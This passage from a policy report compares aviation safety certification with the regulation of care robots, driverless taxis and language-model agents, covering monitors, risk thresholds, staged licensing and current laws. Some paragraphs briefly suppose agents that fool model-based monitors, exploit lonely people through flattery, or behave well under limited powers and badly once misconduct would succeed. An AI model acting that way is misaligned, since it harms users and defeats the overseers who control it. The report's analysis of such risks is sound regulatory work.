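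One wrong belief about people thus lowered the class of the failure, and with it the limit and the redundancy. The same could easily happen with a care robot. Its makers might class a misleading message to the resident's daughter as a minor failure because they assume the resident would notice and correct it. If he has dementia, he may not, and the robot's messaging software will have been checked far too little.

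Car makers build a similar assumption into their safety levels. As Lohn describes, they grade a failure by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. A driverless taxi has no driver to keep control, so some of its systems need a higher safety level than they would in an ordinary car.

### How aviation treats machine learning

Aviation regulators have been very cautious about approving learned components, a sign that AI systems are too different from aircraft software for the same methods to work. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, explains why DO-178C suits machine learning so badly. Nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network (a number learned in training) to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also nearly useless, because the code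 that runs a network is a short loop of arithmetic. Almost any input will run all of it, whereas the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

Two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE International, have been writing a joint standard for this purpose, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Sherifi reports that at the end of 2024 it was still in development, with guidelines only for AI that assists people. This is the lowest of the levels in EASA's plan:

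| EASA level | What the AI does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people gather and analyse information | A person |
| 1B | Helps people make decisions | A person |
| 2 | Decides and acts while people oversee it | A person, who can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with less oversight | A person, who can still override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | The AI |

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI, which cover only levels 1 and 2, and took comments on them until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A driverless taxi with nobody able to intervene would be at level 3B, and a care robot alone with a sleeping resident would be close to it. Aviation has therefore not yet worked out how to approve autonomous AI, although people cite it as a model for doing so.

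The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI in 2024 that distinguishes between "learned" AI, which developers finish training before use, and "learning" AI, which keeps learning during use. Engineers can check each version of a learned system before installing it, but a check on a learning system may be out of date the next day. The FAA intends to proceed gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

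NASA and several aerospace companies have tried to define the properties that any approved system must have, however it was built. Sherifi describes these "overarching properties" as intent (the defined behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system behaves as defined) and innocuity (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm). Intent corresponds to validation, and correctness to verification. Innocuity is very hard to show for a language-model agent. A brake manufacturer can search its code for functions that nobody asked for, but a language model can do many things that its developer never required and can't list.

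Other industries have had stricter written standards. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, point out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, advises against AI at the second of its four safety levels and above, partly because such software is difficult to understand, predict and test. They found that the main standard for cars did not mention AI.

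### Simple monitors around learned components

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by not relying on the learned component for safety. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to do this. If a neural network controls a function alone, it has to meet all the safety requirements for that function. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted way to determine how often such a network fails. One group claims to have done so for a safety-critical use in aviation, but withheld its explanation of how. Fenn and colleagues conclude that a network without protection is probably acceptable only where its failure would have minor consequences.

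A common alternative is to add a monitor. Suppose a network steers a small aircraft, and a separate program rejects any command that would tilt the wings by more than 30 degrees. Engineers can then develop the monitor to level A and the network only to level C. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one in a million of these commands to bring the rate down to one in a billion hours. This would be hard to show by testing, but engineers can prove that such a simple program never passes a command for a larger angle. They would still have to account for a broken sensor or a fault in the computer that runs the monitor.

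The system also needs a safe response when the monitor rejects a command. Fenn and colleagues note that the arrangement assumes losing the function is less serious than letting it malfunction. An aircraft can't stop steering, so it also needs a backup, perhaps a conventional autopilot developed to level A. Sherifi describes a switch that monitors the learned controller and transfers control to the backup when it detects a problem.

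Fenn and colleagues warn that checking whether a command lies within a fixed range may not be enough. A network may perform badly in some conditions, such as low sun, and give commands that look normal but are wrong. A monitor that could recognise those conditions would be more complicated and harder to verify.

This problem is much worse for ethical conduct. The payment program from the section on formal verification is a simple monitor, because it only checks whether an account is on the approved list. A similar program could stop a care robot from messaging anyone the resident hasn't named. But no simple program can recognise that an agent is exploiting someone's loneliness. Developers can use another language model as the monitor, and it may catch a good deal, but nobody can develop a language model to level A, and the same things may fool both models.

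Monitors that only block actions also can't correct a harmful failure to act. If the robot's perception system mistakes a collapsed man for a resting one, the robot gives no command for a monitor to reject. A simple backup could help, such as a timer that calls a neighbour if the man hasn't moved or spoken for an hour, though it would sometimes raise a false alarm when he was asleep.

### Which parts of the aviation regime carry over

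A regulator can adopt aviation's methods separately. Some would work for AI now, while others depend on conditions that AI systems don't meet.

| Part | Care robot with explicit rules | Driverless taxi | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | For defined breaches, per decision | For injuries, per mile | Only for narrowly defined breaches |
| Development rigour | For the rules and the program that applies them | For conventional software | For the software around the model |
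| Redundancy | For sensing and calling for help | For sensing, steering and braking | Weak, because similar models share faults |
| Restricted operating conditions | By task and type of home | By area, road and weather | By limiting tools and permissions |
| Change control | Yes | Yes, with faster approval | Partly, because models change so often |
| Incident investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone notices the harm |
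| Independent authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method behind the one-in-a-billion figure is more useful than the figure itself. Suppose human carers seriously betray a resident's confidence once in 20,000 hours of work, the regulator wants robots to do ten times better, and engineers identify 20 ways in which a robot could do it. The limit for each way would then be one betrayal in four million hours. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 robots would have to run non-stop for about 16 months without a failure to support that limit. The starting figure is the weak point. I invented it because reliable counts of such betrayals by human carers are hard to come by.

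Some ethical decisions arise too rarely for an hourly failure rate to be useful. Lohn describes a second scale in IEC 61508 for systems that are seldom used, with limits from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. Such a limit would suit the robot's response to a fall. The aviation limit would be a strange choice for the taxi, because one death in a billion hours is about 270 times stricter than the human record. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used comes to one death in about 3.7 million hours. A fleet would have to drive 75 billion miles without a death to show that it met the aviation limit.

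**Development rigour** carries over to code that people write. The care robot's decision program and the agent's payment program could both meet most of the objectives for level A. Nobody yet knows which development practices reliably produce good conduct in the learned parts. Aviation published the first version of its software standard in 1982 and has since revised it from experience. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. That may be the fastest way to learn, but compliance with a rough practice gives a regulator much less assurance than compliance with DO-178C.

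**Redundancy.** The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists techniques for making a design fail safely, including warnings, safety margins and limits on the damage a failure can do. Fenn and colleagues add that a design usually needs at least two such techniques. The taxi can carry several kinds of sensor, and the care robot can have a second way to call for help. A second copy of a language model adds little protection because it has the same faults as the first. Models from different companies may differ more, but they have learned from much of the same text.

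A regulator can limit a driverless taxi's approval to one city in dry weather, then extend it as evidence accumulates. Homes are harder to classify, but a regulator could approve a household robot to fetch and carry before letting it handle medicine. Nobody can restrict what people will say to a general-purpose agent, so the practical option is to restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them.

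**Change control.** An aircraft maker needs approval before it changes a certified design, and a poorly examined change can do great harm, as it did with the 737 MAX. Developers replace language models every few months, and they may need to repair a newly discovered weakness within hours. A regulator could let them make such a repair without waiting for approval if they repeat an agreed set of tests and report the results afterwards. The tests might miss a new fault, but leaving a known weakness open to attackers would often be worse.

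Aviation-style incident investigation needs no failure rate and no theory of how the system works. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, says in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that under international rules, investigators try to establish what happened and prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. He thinks this culture of learning is particularly relevant to AI. Many ethical breaches are harder to notice than a crash, so investigators would also need complaints from users, samples of conversations and records that the developer can't alter. Someone would have to protect the privacy of the people in those records.

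**Independent authority.** All three systems need a body that can refuse approval and can judge the evidence for itself. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash followed. The gap in expertise between companies and governments is probably wider in AI than in aviation.

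An agent that takes instructions and uses tools also resembles a pilot in some respects. States license pilots through examinations and supervised experience, keep checking their fitness and can withdraw the licence. Lohn considers this approach for AI but thinks software standards suit it better for now, because operator licences were designed for humans. Supervised experience and revocable approval would still be sensible conditions for an agent.

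### The calls for aviation-style regulation in 2026

The comparison with aviation became prominent in 2026. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a regime modelled on agencies such as the FAA. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote on 17 September that AI would in time need arrangements similar to those of civil aviation. Amodei and Teo have different parts of the aviation regime in mind.

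| Part | Amodei | Teo |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | Safety thresholds, with no values | None |
| Development rigour | Security standards, and risk assessments from the start of training | Standards for building and maintaining systems, and trained staff |
| Redundancy | No specific proposal | Layers of safeguards |
| Restricted operating conditions | Power to block a model's release or internal use | No specific proposal |
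| Change control | A new assessment for each new frontier model | No specific proposal |
| Incident investigation | Compulsory reporting of serious incidents | No specific proposal |
| Independent authority | A government agency, or private testers that the government licenses | National testing, with international cooperation |

Amodei's June proposal would require qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also let the government block or reverse a release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply only to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and of revenue or research spending. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and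 report serious security incidents within 15 days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

In another essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants evaluators inside every frontier company and a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model may help build its successor. He argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

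Earlier assessments would help close the pre-release gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. In aviation, by contrast, a prototype rarely endangers anyone except its test crew, so AI may need more in this respect than aviation's regime offers.

Critics doubt both Amodei and his proposals. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's later call for binding law partly meets this objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports compulsory audits but fears that companies could satisfy them without becoming safer. He also reports that outside evaluators have not received the full access companies promised. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants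 a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

Neither Amodei nor Teo asks for a failure rate of one in a billion, or for any other measured rate. This is sensible, given how little aviation relies on measuring software reliability. Amodei's four areas of risk leave out most of the conduct this report covers. For example, an agent could pass every test he proposes and still use flattery to get a lonely man to spend his savings.

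Teo's proposal is broader because it concerns trust in the technology generally, but much less definite. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law quoted by The Straits Times, identifies a difficulty for both proposals. He says nobody disputes that aircraft must be rigorously safe, whereas people barely agree on how much priority safety should have in AI.

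## What makes a demand for assurance reasonable

Regulators had to decide how much safety was enough long before anyone sold AI. Chemical plants, railways and gas boilers occasionally kill people, but societies still use them. The tests regulators developed for such cases can give different results for the same machine, and nobody designed them to assess ethical conduct.

### Tests for enough safety

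The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Britain. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it calls a risk "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and under proper control. Some people may still object to it. HSE gives these guidelines for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Annual risk of death | HSE's view |
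|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, HSE chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that miners, quarry workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. The limit for the public is ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite", since most industries keep risks well below them.

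The middle region matters more in practice. "As low as reasonably practicable" means that an operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a taxi fleet causes one death a year and an extra sensor would halve that. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor is worth £1 million a year. The operator would have to fit it if it cost £1 million a year, and probably if it cost £3 million, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly more, but would not have to if it cost £100 million.

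Other regulators compare a new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers require it to be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or at least as good overall. A new signalling system could pass this test with more accidents at level crossings if it prevented enough collisions elsewhere. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly concluded in 2017 that the state should license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. But the commission also ruled out offsetting one victim against another.

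Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the Act, the Department for Transport explains that this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition, the skill of someone who could enter training as a driving examiner.

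The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target. Small pilots can't supply enough data to test one, police crash records are unreliable in some regions, and the results would arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The department proposes to judge how a vehicle behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards. It believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers.

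That inference is weaker for machines than for people. A person who drives well for an hour probably also knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, because people share a lot of background knowledge. A machine could drive just as well and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Inspectors would still need crash records to confirm what they inferred.

### Two answers about one taxi

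A driverless taxi can meet HSE's limits for individual risk but fail the comparison with human drivers, or the reverse. HSE didn't write its limits for traffic, but they are easy to apply as an illustration.

Suppose a woman travels ten miles a day by taxi. At the American death rate used earlier, 1.09 per 100 million miles, her annual risk with a human driver would be about 1 in 25,000. This overstates the danger to her, because it counts pedestrians and people in other cars as well. Two imaginary taxis would fare as follows:

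| Taxi | Her annual risk | HSE's limits | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes 50% more deaths than average drivers | 1 in 17,000 | Tolerable, if nobody can reasonably reduce it | Fails |
| Causes 90% fewer deaths than average drivers | 1 in 250,000 | Tolerable, but the operator must keep looking for improvements | Passes easily |

HSE's limits and the comparison with human drivers work better together, with the comparison as a minimum and a continuing duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator who used only HSE's limits could approve a taxi that made the roads more dangerous, while the comparison alone would give no reason to ask for a cheap sensor that could save more lives.

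Averages can also hide a group that does worse. The road safety charity RoSPA warned the British government that overall comparisons with human drivers risk "masking important differences". The Department for Transport therefore proposes that driverless vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

### The argument from what nobody can show

A developer facing a demand for near-perfect ethical conduct might argue as follows:

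- A regulator may not demand what nobody can demonstrate.
- Nobody can demonstrate aircraft-level assurance of ethical conduct.
- A regulator may therefore not demand it.

The claim that the ethical conduct of AI systems can't be given "aircraft-level" assurance is true if the phrase means a measured failure rate of one in a billion, though aircraft software doesn't have that either. If it means developing software as rigorously as aviation does, the claim is partly false, because the same rigour can be applied to the code that people write for an AI system.

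The principle about what regulators may demand draws on an old idea in ethics, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It would therefore be unreasonable to order hospitals to prevent every death. But a requirement for approval applies only to developers who want to release a product, and a developer who can't meet it can comply by not releasing the product. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that some activities are so dangerous and hard to control that no reasonable precaution would give people confidence, and that society may have to do without them.

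A condition that nobody can meet is a ban, and the regulator should describe and defend it as one. Defending it requires comparing what happens without the system to what happens with it. For example, if human carers betray confidences and nobody can show that they rarely do so, demanding near-perfect discretion from robots would protect residents from indiscreet robots only by leaving them with human carers, or with no carer at all.

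### Russell's argument for refusal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, starts from the same lack of evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. His position amounts to this:

- If a system could cause a catastrophe and its developer can't show that the probability is low enough, the regulator should refuse approval.
- The most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe.
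- Their developers can't show that the probability is low enough.
- Regulators should therefore refuse to approve them.

*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously before release, as the makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines do. Russell conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement for now, and proposed as a minimum "red lines" that systems must not cross, including breaking into other computer systems and defaming real people. In September 2026, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quoted him describing the safety condition as "a barrier across the track" rather than a request to slow down. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety only before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which crossed one of his red lines.

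In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he also reasons that if people accept a one in ten million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Reports differ on the nuclear figure, which Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives as one in a million.

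Compared with HSE's guidelines, this limit looks strict on the risk to an individual but lenient on the risk to society. A one in 100 million annual chance of extinction gives each person a hundredth of the risk that HSE considers broadly acceptable. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 80 deaths a year, far fewer than cars cause. But HSE's guideline for major industrial sites is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be one in 800 billion a year.

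HSE says that its guideline may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, so the calculation doesn't prove that Russell's figure is too high. No calculation from existing practice can determine what the figure should be. Extinction would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it, and the choice of figure depends on how much worse.

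Russell's comparison with present risks is imprecise. In December 2025 he said AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Two months later, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said "10 to 50 million". Dividing a 10% chance of extinction by one in 100 million gives 10 million. Spreading the 10% over 30 years before dividing gives about 350,000. The estimates he cites from chief executives are opinions rather than measurements, and they usually cover no stated period.

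Critics can therefore dispute the claim about catastrophe without refuting Russell's argument, which requires only that catastrophe be a credible possibility. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she thinks the risks are serious. A developer whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 25% can hardly tell a regulator that the possibility isn't credible.

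His principle needs the word "credible", because almost anything could conceivably cause a catastrophe. It also works badly if refusal could be catastrophic too, for example if only advanced AI could stop a coming pandemic. Trials could not show that the chance of catastrophe is as low as one in 100 million, and the proofs Russell hopes for would be only as reliable as their models of the world.

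### Where the arguments part

Both arguments start from the premise that the evidence is missing, but they differ on who should be worse off as a result. *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, guidance on autonomous systems from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes the confidence needed for approval as a subjective judgement and gives only "To be determined" under "Practical guidance".

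A short calculation from decision theory can discipline that judgement. Let c be the regulator's confidence that a system is good enough, H the loss from approving a bad system, and B the loss from refusing a good one. Approval has the better expected result if

c × B > (1 − c) × H, which is the same as c > H ÷ (H + B).

If approving a bad system is as bad as refusing a good one, the regulator needs to be only more than 50% confident that a system is good before approving it. If approving a bad system is 19 times worse, the regulator needs 95% confidence, and if it is a million times worse, about 99.9999%. The burden of proof falls on the developer when wrongly approving a system is much worse than wrongly refusing it, and on the critic when the reverse is true.

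| System | Loss from approving a bad one | How far a regulator could undo it | Loss from refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | Neglect, or betrayed confidences, in many homes | Robots can be recalled, but not secrets | People living alone go without help |
| Driverless taxi | Deaths and injuries | Operators can stop the fleet within hours | Human drivers go on causing crashes |
| Agent on a frontier model | From petty fraud to, in Russell's view, extinction | Little, once somebody has copied the model | Slower research and dearer services |

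Reversibility matters because a mistake does less harm if someone notices it and stops it early. Refusing a system also usually costs less before people depend on it. HSE applies this reasoning to housing near chemical plants. It advises against most new developments where a resident's annual risk of death would exceed ten in a million, a tenth of the limit for the public, partly because not building houses costs less than altering a site that already has them.

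The harm caused by delay is the main reason to accept a lower standard for driverless cars. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared two policies for the United States. One released the cars when they were 10% safer than average human drivers, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the earlier release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and improved with use.

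If a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars that are 10% safer could do half the driving, delaying those cars by ten years would lead to 20,000 more deaths. The Department for Transport gives the same kind of reason for not setting its standard above that of careful and competent drivers.

The argument assumes that regulators can tell when cars are 10% safer. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, the same early release would cause 20,000 extra deaths instead of preventing that many. To distinguish a 10% improvement from chance, a regulator would need a record of 25 billion miles, over which human drivers would have caused about 270 deaths. That is more than 90 times the distance Waymo's taxis have driven. Injuries are much more common, and at the rate Waymo expects, human drivers would have 270 injury crashes in only about 70 million miles. The harm from delay therefore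 justifies a modest standard with evidence from injuries, but not release without evidence.

The case for early release is much weaker for frontier models, because a catastrophe could be permanent while a delay only postpones most of the benefits. Some people may die waiting for a cure, however. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is tiny will reach a different answer from Russell, because they start out much more confident that the system is safe.

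### Harms that don't fit one scale

The calculation requires H and B to be in the same unit. Regulators can argue about the exchange rate for deaths and injuries, but many ethical failures have no obvious exchange rate. HSE offers numerical limits only for deaths, and says that people don't even agree on how to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person.

Regulators still have good reason to try to use one scale. Their money is limited, and without a common measure they could spend millions preventing trivial disclosures while ignoring dangerous robots. Every decision also implies some exchange rate between harms, and stating it at least lets people object.

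But setting a price for each wrong would permit too much. Suppose a taxi company finds that refusing wheelchair users shortens its roadside stops and prevents one death a year. If the regulator priced each refusal at £50, 10,000 refusals would cost £500,000 and preventing the death would be worth £2 million, so on this calculation the company should keep refusing them. Most people would say this is the wrong way to decide. Disabled passengers have a right to equal service, and the company has to find a safer way to stop.

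A right of this kind is more plausible as a limit on what a developer may choose. It can't require a zero probability of violation, since no machine could meet that standard. An agent that sells its users' medical details to advertisers violates their rights by design, and a regulator should reject it whatever its benefits. If an agent reveals such a detail by mistake once in a million conversations, the regulator can treat this residual risk much as HSE treats other risks, by setting a limit and imposing a duty to reduce it.

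Learned behaviour makes that boundary less clear. A hiring program may favour men even though nobody told it to. But once an audit shows the developer this pattern, continuing to use the program becomes a choice.

The University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) lists psychological harm, discrimination and threats to autonomy among the issues regulators must now debate with the public. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell advised governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". For a care robot, that could mean limits on injuries per year and accidental disclosures per conversation, and a ban on deceiving the resident for the company's gain.

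### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Some researchers want similar limits for the most capable models. *Taking control*, a 2023 policy proposal, would require developers to give affirmative evidence that extinction risk is below an acceptable threshold before they run critical experiments. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark asked companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after a physicist who is said to have accepted the first nuclear test because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below one in three million.

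Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examine such proposals in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known virus. They found that companies had set capability thresholds but did not seem to use risk thresholds. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but capabilities are far easier to test. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

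Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing more than 1,000 people. If analysts think 100 people a year will try, each attempt may have at most about a one in a million chance of succeeding because of the model. Developers would then look for a test result that marks where the chance rises above that level, and use it as the capability threshold. If 10,000 people try instead, the same threshold allows about a 1 in 100 chance per year, which is 100 times the government's limit.

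This weakness is a reason to publish the assumptions along with the limit. A company without a risk threshold still decides how much danger to accept when it chooses a capability threshold, but outsiders can't see that decision.

### Who may set the figure

If regulators ask the public to choose a limit, the answer will depend on the system and on how people understand the question. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Respondents would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and half hoped they would be about 100 times as safe. Judged by injuries, Waymo's taxis would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one.

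When the British government asked whether self-driving vehicles should match careful and competent drivers, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% disagreed. Later, people at six public workshops supported the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average. According to the Department for Transport, they also preferred to describe good driving by behaviour rather than statistics.

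Statistics leave out some things that people reasonably care about. HSE gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the 1990s. That risk was below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but people were still angry that some landlords had put tenants in danger by avoiding cheap safety checks. HSE responded with tougher enforcement. An AI company that saved money by ignoring a known fault would deserve the same treatment, even if the fault rarely caused harm.

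Surveys are a poor guide to limits such as one in 100 million, since few people have a clear sense of how that differs from one in a million. They are more useful for finding out which harms people consider worst, whom they trust and what they would want in return for accepting a risk.

Experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for others. HSE's guideline for accidents with 50 deaths came from a dispute over industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. Engineers could then derive the guideline from a case that had been politically accepted. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung similarly think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds.

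Developers have the weakest claim to choose the figure because they receive much of the benefit and other people bear much of the risk. Russell told AFP that governments that let companies gamble with everyone's lives are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Market Realist, *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’*, 2026). For a catastrophe that crosses borders, even a national parliament lacks the consent of most of the people at risk. An international agreement would make a limit more legitimate, but waiting for one would leave the decision with developers.

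### Licensing in stages

A regulator can license a system in stages instead of fully approving or refusing it. The system starts with few users or limited powers and gains more as evidence accumulates. British developers can already gather evidence from trials and driverless pilots before seeking full authorisation. The conservative method described earlier limits the chance of a failure at each stage if the regulator has good prior evidence.

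A regulator without such evidence could use the 3/n rule to set the length of each stage. If taxis have driven three million miles without a serious crash, the regulator can be 95% confident that their rate is below one per million miles. It could then allow another million miles, in which it would expect at most one serious crash. If there are none, the next stage can be a third of the new total of four million miles. Reaching 300 million miles this way would take about 16 stages. Even Waymo's taxis had about three serious crashes over a similar distance, so the regulator would also need to decide in advance how many crashes should halt the expansion.

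Starting with a small pilot can make approval easier to justify because the regulator can withdraw a bad taxi early, and because evidence from a good one brings wider use closer. The small scale alone doesn't lower the confidence required. If a pilot covers a hundredth of the country, it reduces both the harm from a bad taxi and the benefit from a good one by about the same factor, so the required confidence stays the same.

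The strongest complaint about this approach is that it makes the public part of the test. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians near a driverless taxi have not given informed consent and cannot withdraw. Any release exposes people to risk, and learner drivers also practise on public roads, but learners have an instructor beside them and people know roughly what mistakes to expect.

The complaint is a better reason to set conditions on a pilot than to ban it. Developers should first learn what they can from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving. The people exposed should share the benefits, receive compensation without having to prove fault, and know who can stop the pilot. A city should not run every early trial in its poorest district, and a robot company should not start with residents who have dementia on the grounds that they complain least.

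A staged licence suits harms that appear gradually and can be stopped. It offers much less protection against a single catastrophe, because a clean record at one stage is weak evidence about a disaster that would happen only once. An agent may also behave well while it can only draft emails and badly when it controls money or other computers, either because the new powers create new ways to fail or because it recognises when misconduct would succeed. Each new power would therefore need its own evidence before the agent received it, and regulators couldn't get that evidence by waiting to see what happened if the power could lead to an irreversible disaster.

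## What regulators and auditors ask for now

Most of the laws in the table below require the developer to write down how it will manage risks, and some also require an outsider to check that the developer kept to the plan. None of them licenses an AI system in stages or sets a maximum probability of harm. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Claim to support | Evidence | Who checks | Number set |
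|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Residual risk is acceptable, and accuracy is appropriate | Risk records and tests | Usually the developer | None; the developer sets thresholds |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Model evaluations and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office, often with outside evaluators | None; the developer sets tiers |
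| California SB 53 | The developer follows its published framework | Published reports and incident reports | State officials | Size of a catastrophe, but not its probability |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compliance with whichever state law the audit covers | Audit report | Registered auditors, or verifiers with a state credential | None; audits are optional |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer follows its published framework | Published reports and incident reports | State officials | No limit on probability |
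| Illinois SB 315 | The developer substantially complies with the Act | Annual audit from 2028 | Independent auditor and state officials | No limit on probability |
| White House accord | The company's controls work as intended | Internal and outside assessments | An outside auditor and a board committee | None; the accord is voluntary |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A hiring tool has had a bias audit in the past year | Selection rates by sex and race | Independent auditor and a city department | A ratio to publish, with no minimum |

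The numbers in the state laws mostly determine who has to comply. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful have passed. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is a tenth of that. A company that builds care robots or driverless taxis with smaller models falls outside all three state laws.

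California also defines catastrophic risk by size, as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The definition doesn't include a probability, so a developer that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such an event and another that tolerates 1 in a million could both publish a framework and follow it.

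### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. Article 9 requires the developer to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so this duty covers far more ethical conduct than the American laws on frontier models do.

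Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has fixed beforehand. R-BED has the same safeguard against choosing a limit after seeing the results, but the Act lets the developer choose the limit. Suppose one company allows its hiring tool to reject 5% of suitable applicants and measures 4%, while a rival allows 1% and measures 2%. The first tool passes and the second fails, although the second rejects a smaller share of suitable applicants.

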